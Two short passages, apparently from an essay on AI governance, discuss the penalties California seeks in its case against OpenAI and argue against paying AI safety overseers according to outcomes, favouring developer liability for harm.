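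California's case shows that penalties can also be small. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The orders to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

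Paying overseers by outcome is a poor idea. It would strengthen officials' existing incentive to delay, and directors might refuse to serve on a safety committee if one unlucky release could ruin them. It would be fairer to make developers pay for the harm their models cause, and to discipline overseers for things they control, such as ignoring a written warning or failing to use a power when their own evidence warranted it.
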